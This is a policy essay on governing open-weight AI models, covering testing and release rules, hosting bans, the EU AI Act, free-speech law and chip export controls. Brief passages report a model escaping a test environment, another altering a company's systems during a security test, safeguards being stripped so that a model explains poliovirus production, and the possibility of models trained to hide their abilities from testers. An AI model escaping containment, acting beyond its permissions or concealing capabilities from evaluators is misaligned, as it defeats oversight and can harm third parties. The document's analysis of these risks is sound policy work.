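Buying time can still be worthwhile if defenders use it. Project Glasswing's partners, for example, were meant to find and repair software flaws before attackers had a model as good as Mythos 5. But the delay would have been short, because even if the US government had never lifted its order, people abroad could have downloaded a model with comparable hacking abilities, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, by early November. Only the Chinese government could have stopped that release, and its draft was still open for comment.

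## Restricting publication, hosting and business use of weights

Export licences do little once a developer has published a model's weights, but a government can still regulate domestically who may publish a model, host it, use it in a business or keep a copy. The more people a rule covers, the harder it is for officials to notice when someone breaks it. Violations of possession rules, which apply to everyone with a computer, are therefore harder to detect than violations of publication rules, which apply to a small number of developers.

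### Testing before release

A testing rule would require developers to test a sufficiently capable model before publishing it. They would have to show an agency or an approved laboratory how much the model helps someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. If the model failed, the developer could not publish the weights.

Without a rule restricting the publication of weights, each company decides for itself what to release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Some developers have safety frameworks but don't show that they follow them. Meta, for example, released its most advanced open-weight models of early 2025 without publishing an assessment of them against its own framework.

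Critics object that anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards after it passes a risk review. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives an example that seems to support them. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy replies that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, but this reply is weak because the provider of a closed model can withdraw the altered version.

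Testers can remove a model's safeguards themselves and measure how harmful it is without them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b by fine-tuning it as an attacker might. If a model is harmless even then, it matters much less that users can remove its refusals. The result depends on the testers' methods, though, and someone may later find a better way to fine-tune the model.

An agency can easily see that a well-known company has published an untested model. It would have more trouble discovering that the company tested carelessly or trained the model to hide what it can do. A determined person can avoid the rule by downloading an older model or one from a country that doesn't require tests.

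The Trump administration began reviewing the most capable American models in 2026 but apparently left out open-weight ones. The programme is officially voluntary, though MacCarthy says companies that refuse to cooperate risk export controls. He thinks excluding open-weight models makes no sense. During a security test, a contractor's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would apparently need no review. By mid-October the government still had not published its framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covers.

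### Staged release to verified users

A developer can also release a model in stages, for example by first offering it as a hosted service, then giving the weights to verified researchers, and publishing them only if no alarming problems emerge. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of this kind, with more openness for models that developers have shown to be safe. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it published four increasingly large versions of its language model GPT-2 over nine months and watched for misuse between releases.

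A rule requiring staged release would bind the developer and everyone who receives an early copy. Recipients would have to prove who they are and promise not to share the weights. The developer would usually discover a breach only when the weights appeared in public, as Meta did with LLaMA. A determined individual can still get the weights by waiting for a leak or applying under a false identity.

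Releasing a model in stages therefore allows months of observation at best. This is still useful, because a developer that finds a problem while the model is only a hosted service can fix it for every user. The benefit shrinks if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

### Duties on hosting sites

Most people get open-weight models from a few large sites, especially Hugging Face. A law could require these sites to refuse models without a test certificate, keep records of who uploads what, and remove a model when an agency orders it. American law already imposes a similar removal duty for intimate images posted without consent. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives websites 48 hours after a valid request to remove such images and requires reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

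A hosting site can easily find identical copies of a banned model by calculating a short number, called a hash, from each file's contents and comparing it with the hashes of banned files. But changing even one weight or quantising the model changes the hash. Hugging Face already had more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, so its staff could not examine each one by hand.

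Officials can check for breaches by looking at the site. A determined individual can use a foreign site or BitTorrent.

### Bans on cloud hosting and business use

Regulators can easily enforce a ban on cloud hosting against companies that sell a model's answers by the token, because these companies advertise which models they offer. But if a customer rents a bare server and uploads a private copy, the cloud company would have to look inside its customers' machines to find it. Hospitals and banks rent servers partly on the understanding that nobody will inspect what they store there.

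A ban on business use covers many more organisations, but companies have strong reasons to obey. They have auditors, insurers, and employees who may report them. The law firm Cooley advises companies to review licensing, intellectual property, privacy and security before they deploy an open-weight model, and lawyers doing that review would also notice that the model was illegal. A company could still break the ban unknowingly if it bought software with an outlawed model built in.

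Neither ban affects someone running a model at home. This is the main objection of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to stopping American companies from using Chinese models. He argues that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so the ban would mostly protect American AI companies from competition.

### Penalties for possession

A possession offence covers everyone, including people who never go online. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, contained a narrow offence of possessing, making or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to generate images of child sexual abuse, with up to five years in prison. Nobody has a lawful reason to own such a tool, so the offence threatens few innocent people.

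A general-purpose model is different because nearly all its owners use it lawfully. In January 2025, the US senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology. According to news reports, downloading a DeepSeek model could have carried up to 20 years in prison under the bill. Millions of people would have had to work out whether a file on their computer was illegal. Some could not have known, because people rename models, merge them and build them into other programs.

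Police would find most breaches only while searching a computer for another reason, and a careful owner can encrypt the disk. A possession offence could still help in a few cases by letting police charge someone who was plainly preparing an attack but had not yet bought materials or broken into anything.

### A published model that later fails a test

Suppose an American company publishes a model in January after it passes the tests in use at the time. The file is 65 GB, and people download it 3 million times a month, the rate at which they downloaded gpt-oss-120b in August 2026. In July, researchers discover a new way to fine-tune the model that enables it to guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. The government makes it illegal to publish, host, use or keep the model in the United States.

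By then there have been 18 million downloads. Fewer people than that have a copy, because automated systems often download the same file repeatedly, but nobody has a list of those people.

| Where the model is | What the ban removes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Original page | The page, probably the same day | Nothing |
| Mirrors | Exact copies on large American sites | Foreign sites that ignore the order, and BitTorrent |
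| Modified copies | Those that name the original model | Renamed copies, until someone recognises them |
| Cloud servers | Services that sell the model by name | Private copies on rented machines, and services abroad |
| Companies | Nearly all open use in the United States | Use hidden inside suppliers' products, and foreign companies |
| Private disks | Copies whose owners choose to delete them | Every other copy, in full working order |

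The modified copies would take the most work. Many uploaders state which model they started from, so Hugging Face could find thousands of versions with a simple search. Uploaders who wanted to keep a version online would then leave that information out. The site would therefore need a way to recognise a model from its weights or behaviour, and would have to decide how much of the original a copy must contain before the ban applies.

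A similar order in 2013 did little to stop copies from spreading. *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (Blackman, 2020) recounts how the State Department ordered Cody Wilson, the founder of Defense Distributed, to remove files from the internet after he created the first 3D-printed gun. People had already downloaded the plans about 100,000 times in two days, and the files continued to circulate through file-sharing sites. Gun plans, however, are small files that anyone with a suitable printer can use. Our imaginary model needs a workstation costing well over $10,000, so many people with a copy could not run it at a useful speed without renting a server.

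### Would ordinary use stop?

MacCarthy argues that a ban can work without stopping every download. It would reach the large download sites and cloud companies, so he expects an outlawed model to become hard to get. He expects any copies left on the black market to appeal to ordinary companies and users no more than other black-market goods do.

The first part isn't true of everyone, since a person can get a file through BitTorrent or from a friend and run a small model on a gaming PC. But MacCarthy is probably right about most ordinary use. Companies would quickly give up an illegal model if a legal one were nearly as good, and most individuals wouldn't bother with file-sharing networks to get help with their homework. Nobody has measured how much use would remain.

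A hosting ban would restrict access to large models more than small ones. If hosting Kimi K3 were banned, nearly everyone in the United States who doesn't own a data-centre server would lose access to it, unless they were willing to use a foreign host. The same ban would restrict access to Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B much less, because that model fits on a single graphics card.

MacCarthy also compares outlawed models to guns, pirated films and child sexual abuse images, which governments ban even though criminals still get them. Guns are the weakest comparison because, unlike model weights, they can't be copied in minutes. Copyright is closer. Piracy has survived decades of lawsuits, but most people now pay for a streaming service because it's easier. This suggests a ban on a model will work best when a convenient legal model can replace it.

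Even if a ban sharply reduced use of a model, most of the people it was meant to stop would keep using it. Suppose a million people use the model and 1,000 of them intend harm. After the ban, 95% of the ordinary users give it up, but only 20% of the dangerous ones do, because they were already willing to break the law. Total use falls by about 95%, to roughly 50,750 people, and 800 of the dangerous users remain. The percentages are invented, but any ban that relies on willingness to obey will have this pattern to some degree.

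An AI agent can also do damage when its user means no harm. MacCarthy notes that security researchers saw Kimi K3 escape from a test environment, though without breaking into anyone else's site. If a ban reduces total use, such accidents should fall roughly in proportion. A ban therefore makes more sense for a model that behaves dangerously in normal work than for one whose main danger is that it can help a terrorist.

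Banning one model would achieve little if an equally capable one stayed on sale, because users would quickly switch to it. To prevent this, the government would need to test every model of similar ability, including foreign ones, and repeat the tests as fine-tuning methods improved.

### What the EU AI Act asks

The European Union's AI Act already sets binding rules for open-weight models. It covers general-purpose models on the EU market wherever the developer is based. Each developer must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

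The Act excuses developers from the first two duties if they publish the model's weights and information about its design under a free licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Developers who use more restrictive custom licences may not qualify.

No such exemption applies to a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the threshold. Above the threshold, a developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Publishing the weights changes what the developer can do to meet each duty.

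| Duty | Can the developer still meet it after publishing the weights? |
|---|---|
| Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | Yes, and it can correct them later |
| Testing | Yes, but a bad result doesn't change the existing copies |
| Reducing systemic risk | Partly, through warnings and safer new versions |
| Reporting serious incidents | Yes, if it hears about them |
| Protecting the weights from theft | No, since anyone can have them |

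The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that it recommends the same core safety measures before release for open and closed models. For open-weight models, it puts more emphasis on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on them, because developers can't easily monitor these models after release. Mistral, the French open-weight developer, reportedly agreed to follow the code.

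The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order the developer to withdraw a model from the market. For open weights, withdrawal would remove the model from its original page and put pressure on companies, much as in the hypothetical American case.

The Act also places few duties on people who alter models. Under Commission guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model generally takes on a developer's responsibilities only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Removing a model's refusals can take minutes, so it falls far below that threshold. Someone who uses the altered model for personal reasons also has no duties under the Act as a user, although other laws still apply to any crime.

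### How the American dispute began

The United States considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it for the time being. President Biden had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to study models with at least tens of billions of parameters whose abilities could seriously threaten security. In July 2024, NTIA concluded that the evidence didn't justify restrictions but didn't rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks, compare it with set thresholds and be ready to act if a model crossed them. President Trump revoked the order that required the study in January 2025.

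The question came up again in July 2026, when Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Officials considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories, and some reportedly also wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The stated reason was often distillation, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called theft.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that critics such as David Sacks saw a risk of regulatory capture by the largest American developers, meaning that safety rules might protect these companies by making it harder for rivals to release models. OpenAI said it supported open models within a national framework, but did not explain how that would work.

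On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organisations published an open letter against "premature restrictions on open models". They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also asked the government to treat distillation as a normal technique and act only against unlawful uses of it. OpenAI and Google added their names within days of publication. ComplexDiscovery counted 77 signatories on the following Tuesday, when Anthropic and Amazon had still not signed.

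### Amodei's reply

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. In a blog post on 27 July, Amodei denied that the company had ever called for a ban. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military dominance or repression. He fears this whether or not the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that China's army keeps secret.

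His second fear is that models will be misused in cyberattacks or biological attacks, or will pursue goals their developers didn't intend. He accepts that open weights may increase these risks. He recommends keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

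In Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Mike Masnick finds it hypocritical for companies to complain about distillation when they trained their own models on whatever they could find, including, in Anthropic's case, a library of pirated books. He has a point about consistency, but it doesn't show whether distillation helps China catch up.

A larger gap in Amodei's testing rule is that the United States can't stop a Chinese company such as Moonshot from publishing a model in China after it fails. The United States would have to either restrict hosting and business use at home, which Amodei says does nothing about bad actors, or persuade China to test models too. He says testing must be global to work, and he thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because they threaten China as well.

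In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), MacCarthy argues that the government should treat Chinese models like any others, requiring safety tests and banning models that fail. He thinks that making tests a condition of selling in the United States would give Washington more influence in talks with Beijing. Both men support testing and oppose banning models just because they are Chinese, but they disagree about whether a domestic ban is worth having after a failed test. The answer depends on whether accidents or deliberate attacks are the greater danger.

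### Competition, sovereignty and political freedom

Much of the later debate was about effects other than safety. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares a ban on Chinese models with the steep American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It argues that the tariffs left Americans with higher prices and less choice while Chinese carmakers took over markets elsewhere. A ban on models could do the same, because foreign companies would keep using the best model they could get. The comparison works fairly well for businesses, which would obey the ban and pay more. It is less useful for deciding how a government should treat a model that has failed a safety test.

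Brookings also argues that open models can be more secure because anyone can examine them. This is less true of weights than of ordinary open-source software. A programmer can spot a mistake by reading source code, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can find a hidden flaw by reading them. Researchers have to run and analyse the model instead, which open weights make much easier.

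Sovereignty here means a country's control over the technology it depends on. Zhipu AI, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the American export order took Claude Fable 5 offline. The Next Web reports that Zhipu cited the order as evidence that customers can't rely on American models, and that its shares rose 33%. A country that wants a model nobody can switch off has a strong reason to reject rules against open weights. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) raised the effect on sovereignty in November and also asked whether a government could implement a ban.

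The strongest moral argument for allowing private copies is political freedom. Gladstein wrote in the Journal of Democracy in November that the Human Rights Foundation had helped dozens of activists work with AI. Some had made apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating when the internet is down. An American ban could remove the sites such activists download from and discourage American companies from making new models for them, though it would not make the activists criminals in their own countries. It could also give an authoritarian government an excuse to pass its own possession law.

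The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* is neutral on open weights and doubts that they can last, but sees no need to spend political effort on banning them now. If closed models stay about six months ahead and turn out to be safe, they could provide early warning of dangerous open models and help people prepare. That is reassuring only if someone acts on the warning, and six months may be far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine against a biological threat.

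### Are weights speech?

In the United States, a developer could challenge many of these rules under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts there are especially suspicious of laws that require a permit before someone publishes. If weights count as speech, a rule that forbids a developer from posting them until an agency approves them would be such a law.

The closest cases come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it. The State Department refused permission for both. Bernstein sued and won, and a panel of federal appeal judges upheld the ruling in 1999. The judges reasoned that source code was speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to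 one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel said it was not deciding whether the same applies to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the dispute ended without another ruling, so *Bernstein* has no legal force. Other courts followed its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor challenged similar limits on posting encryption programs, and a different appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But in 2001, an appeal court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech and still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did.

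Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are much closer to object code than to source code. A person who knows Python can read and understand the source code of a small model, but even an expert sees its weights only as a list of numbers that serve mainly as instructions for a machine. Rozenshtein also borrows law professor Orin Kerr's reply to *Junger*, which is that a padlock isn't speech, even though handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works.

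Other arguments focus on what models produce. A 2024 commentary in Lawfare argues that large language models are a form of pure speech because developers make them out of human expression. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive a model's answers, and that a developer makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data and sets guardrails. These arguments are stronger against a law that dictates a model's political output than against one that keeps a model's weights off a website because the model helps people make viruses.

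Rozenshtein accepts that limits on weights may violate users' rights if they stop people from using a model at all, but he thinks this is rare because most people use hosted models. Someone who needs a model that works offline and keeps no records elsewhere has no hosted substitute. A ban on every capable open-weight model would therefore be harder to defend than a ban on a single model that had failed a test.

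Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment limits rules on open models, and legal scholars disagree about how serious an obstacle it is. The digital-rights group CDT (2024) told NTIA that the First Amendment might force the government to tailor such rules. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, scholars who disagreed about the merits of SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, agreed that the free-speech case against it was quite weak. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow path for federal rules after a series of Supreme Court decisions.

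Vagle proposed in October 2026 that lawmakers include First Amendment protections in any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights are eventually found to be speech. American courts have long required safeguards when officials license speech, such as clear criteria, a short deadline for the decision and quick review by a judge. The *Bernstein* panel objected to the encryption rules partly because they lacked these safeguards and gave officials almost unlimited discretion.

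These protections would add little work for a testing agency. It could publish the abilities it tests for, decide within a fixed number of weeks and give its reasons to a court if it blocked a release. Secrecy would be the hardest part, because an agency that explained exactly how a model helps to make a virus would reveal some of the dangerous information. A judge could review that evidence in private, as American judges already do with classified material. The administration's unpublished framework would be much harder to defend if officials used it to block an open release, because developers could not know in advance what they had to prove.

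## Limits on chips and rented computing power

A ban can't delete the copies of a model that people already have, but those copies need chips to run. Chips can't be duplicated as quickly as models, so governments have tried to control compute, the processing power that models need for training and inference. In November 2026 the United States extended its controls on the sale of advanced chips to cover rentals as well.

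### Why regulators turned to chips

The 2024 paper *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives four reasons for regulating compute. Large amounts of it are detectable, because the chips fill a building and draw megawatts of power. It is excludable, because a chip in one company's rack cannot also be in another's. Officials can measure it by counting chips and looking up their speed. Very few companies supply it. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

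These reasons hold for chips in bulk but help much less with a single gaming card.

The effect of a limit on chips depends on what the chips are used for. Training new weights takes the most chips at once. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took the equivalent of 1,000 H100 chips running for about three months, and leading models take many more. Serving a model to the public also takes many chips, for as long as customers use it. Running one private copy takes a graphics card for a small model or a server for a very large one. If a government halved a country's supply of advanced chips, developers there would train new models more slowly and hosts would serve fewer customers, but someone running one copy at home would notice no difference.

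### The rule on remote access

Before November, a Chinese company could not buy Nvidia's best chips but could rent them in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Direct sales of some less advanced chips had also become easier in January, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

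The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to export an advanced chip, or pass one on abroad, knowing that it will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. If a data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Data centres that already had such customers must get one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027.

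The rule regulates the movement and use of the hardware. This is narrower than treating remote access as an export, which is how AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, describes it. Wiley notes that the rule doesn't entirely overturn the bureau's older position on cloud computing. The government therefore has less need for the doubtful argument behind its June order against Anthropic, that giving someone access to a running model is itself an export.

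The rule defines significant compute as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across all the chips that serve the customers in question.

TPP of a chip = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or roughly 200 of Nvidia's newer B300s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count together if they share work as a single system. A Chinese developer might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected companies. That would be enough to serve customers, because each site can run its own copies of the model. It would be much less useful for one large training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

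The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because officials see a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports two exemptions. One covers American companies' own operations in the five countries, provided they report monthly. The other allows data centres to run recommendation systems for Chinese online shops and social media.

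| Situation | Does it need a licence under the November rule? |
|---|---|
| A supplier ships 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian cloud company with only local customers | Yes, because of the destination |
| A supplier ships them to an American company's data centre in Malaysia, for American customers | No, if the supplier files the reports |
| A Japanese data centre rents 1,000 H100s to Moonshot | Yes, because of the customer |
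| A Japanese data centre with no other Chinese customers rents Moonshot eight H100s | No, because this is far below the threshold |
| A Japanese company runs Kimi K3 on its own 1,000 H100s for Japanese customers | Apparently not, because no Chinese company receives the compute |
| A Chinese company builds a data centre in Texas and uses it from abroad | No, because the chips never leave the United States |

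*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out the Texan gap, but the Japanese company running Kimi K3 matters more for open weights. Once Moonshot publishes a model, foreign hosts can serve it worldwide on chips that Moonshot could not rent itself. The rule can therefore slow the training of Moonshot's next model without reducing use of its current one.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also cancelled the 2025 rule, which was never enforced, and removed its entry for model weights from the export control list. American export policy has therefore shifted from controlling weights towards controlling the chips used to produce them.

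Commerce issued the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of acting too slowly against a suspected smuggler. Commerce still has to process the licences and investigate breaches, so it will partly determine how strict the rule is in practice. The bureau is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 and could change the threshold.

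### Early effects on open-weight developers

Suppliers went further than the rule required. On 9 November, before the rule came out, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia wanted its cloud partners to have at least 51% non-Chinese business. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) says that after the rule took effect, some sellers of Nvidia chips refused to supply any cloud company that rented even part of its new capacity to Chinese firms. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business.

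The chips remained in use or went up for sale. Asian data centres looked for American customers, and the price of renting a B300 fell by 7% in a month, to $7.19 an hour. The rule against Chinese developers has therefore made chips slightly cheaper to rent for everyone else, including people who want to run a downloaded Chinese model privately.

The best evidence on the developers comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on anonymous sources. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source attributed the delay partly to American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its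 overseas compute.

Neither report yet shows an effect of the rule. Z.AI was already late for another reason, and Moonshot's figure is a worst-case forecast. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that DeepSeek also began limiting its free users in November to save computing power. The rule dates from the same month, but the shortage may well have started before it.

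If Moonshot's forecast is right, open-weight models could fall much further behind closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the closed models when its weights were released. If nobody else published anything better, that gap would grow to eight months before a successor arrived on the usual schedule, and to 14 months if the time between releases doubled. A gap that long is unlikely because other developers also release open-weight models. Amazon's Ergo was only about six months behind in December, and the rule does not reduce Amazon's supply of chips.

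A shortage of computing power can also push developers towards smaller models. In late November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 375 GB, compared with 1.5 TB for a 3-trillion-parameter model. If the company is right about its performance, limits meant to keep powerful models scarce will have helped produce one that more people can run undetected.

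### Smuggled chips

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. If they were all H100s, which draw 1.6 kilowatts each with cooling, that would be over 900,000 chips. The real number is probably lower because newer chips draw more power.

Part of their case rests on public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending. Much of this mismatch arises because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records only its first destination. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the servers that went through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is far too high for ordinary ones. This is good evidence that AI servers are reaching China through those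 countries, but much weaker evidence of how many. The 1.5 gigawatt figure comes from private data that the firm sells to subscribers.

Enforcement is slow. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and the Justice Department's criminal investigation was still open in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Meanwhile, Stan's *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (2026) describes a vendor in Shenzhen who says he also sells to Russians and Iranians. Downing gives a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s.

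A price like that suggests the controls restrict supply, since buyers would otherwise pay the normal price. Inspectors who intercept half of all smuggled chips can seriously delay a developer that needs 10,000. The same inspectors offer far less protection against someone who wants to run one copy of Kimi K3, because a smuggler has to get only one server across the border.

### Customer checks at cloud companies

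Banks must establish who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer". *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) recounts Egan and Heim's proposal for a similar duty on companies that rent out compute for advanced AI. A cloud company would verify its large customers, keep records of what they rent, and refuse or report those on a government list. The November rule already requires something similar of data centres abroad, which must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

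These limits are hard to enforce mainly because a customer may be acting for another company. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba. A data centre that checked only the name on the contract would have missed Alibaba's involvement.

These checks suit training better than inference. A developer that trains a large model signs a contract for thousands of chips over several months, and a cloud company can spend weeks investigating it. Inference has far more customers, and many of their requests come from automated programs.

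Running one private copy of a model can require only a small rental. At $7.19 per chip per hour, a server with eight B300s costs about $58 an hour and has enough memory for Kimi K3. Someone could rent it for a weekend for less than $3,000 and use about 4% of the compute that would trigger the American rule. A government could require identity checks for rentals of this size too, which would give investigators a name to look up later. But the checks would also cover many students, researchers and small companies, and a criminal could use a stolen identity or a provider in another country.

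Cloud companies that sell access to a model can keep more useful records than those that rent out bare servers. Ansari found that OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, while Google normally keeps its own for 90 days. Some business customers can arrange for OpenAI to keep no content. An investigator who learns of a crime four months after it happened may therefore find an account but no prompts.

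### How training thresholds erode

President Biden's revoked order and the EU's rules both used training compute to decide which models needed attention. The order required developers to report models above 10^26 operations, while the EU set its threshold at 10^25. A fixed threshold becomes less effective each year because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute.

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

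Operations needed after t years = original operations ÷ 6^t

Suppose a model takes 10^26 operations to train today. The table shows how many operations it would take to reach the same performance later, and how many H100s a developer would need to finish training in 100 days if each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second.

| Years later | Operations for the same result | H100s for a 100-day run |
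|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 |

After about 15 months, a developer could match the original model without reaching the EU's threshold. After two years, the run would need only slightly more chips than a data centre can rent to a Chinese company without an American licence. After three years, about 17 eight-chip servers would be enough. The sixfold rate is an estimate and may not hold for every ability. Leading laboratories also keep some of their methods secret, so other developers may take longer to benefit.

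In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of such progress. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that those who could already afford it can now train a better one. After two years, a developer that still has 29,000 chips can do as much in 100 days as about a million chips could have done with the old methods. The largest developers will therefore usually be the first to discover a dangerous ability, which gives governments some time to prepare before it spreads.

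That lead may protect people from some dangers but not others. If defenders can use the better model to find and repair software flaws, their advantage may last. But instructions for making a biological virus don't become less dangerous because a large company has a more capable model.

Developers can also stay below a training threshold in four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified and Ansari lists. They can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model that someone has already trained, or use more compute on inference. With more inference compute, a model might try a problem hundreds of times and keep the best answer, so that a model trained with 10^24 operations could do what would otherwise take 10^26. None of the thresholds Ansari reviewed places any duty on inference.

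The largest threshold, 10^26 operations, has already lost much of its use. Anthropic stated in December 2026 that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer operations than that, so neither Biden's reporting order nor the 2025 export rule on weights would have covered those models.

Lowering the threshold sixfold every year would keep up with improvements in efficiency, but within two years it would cover models like gpt-oss-120b, and soon afterwards the work of many universities and start-ups. Ansari would keep thresholds only as a first filter to select models for closer examination. How strictly a model is treated would then depend on tests of what it can do.

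Compute still matters for staying ahead because researchers need chips for the experiments that lead to better methods. A developer with few chips can copy last year's results but will find it harder to improve on them.

### How many copies the hardware can run

Chip limits most clearly affect how many people or AI agents can use a model at once. A single copy in memory can handle many conversations at the same time. The estimates below are based on 40 conversations per copy of gpt-oss-120b, roughly the number that fit in an H100's spare memory at 8,000 tokens each, and on 20 H100s per copy of Kimi K3.

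| Hardware | Copies of gpt-oss-120b | Conversations at once | Copies of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation with four 24 GB gaming cards | 1 | 40 | None |
| Server with eight H100s | 8 | 320 | None, or one with newer chips |
| 760 H100s, the November threshold | 760 | 30,000 | 38 |
| 32-megawatt data centre with 20,000 H100s | 20,000 | 800,000 | 1,000 |

These figures are rough, and longer conversations would reduce them. The workstation would also serve 40 people much more slowly than an H100 would. But the data centre can handle 20,000 times as many conversations as the workstation, a difference too large for such errors to eliminate.

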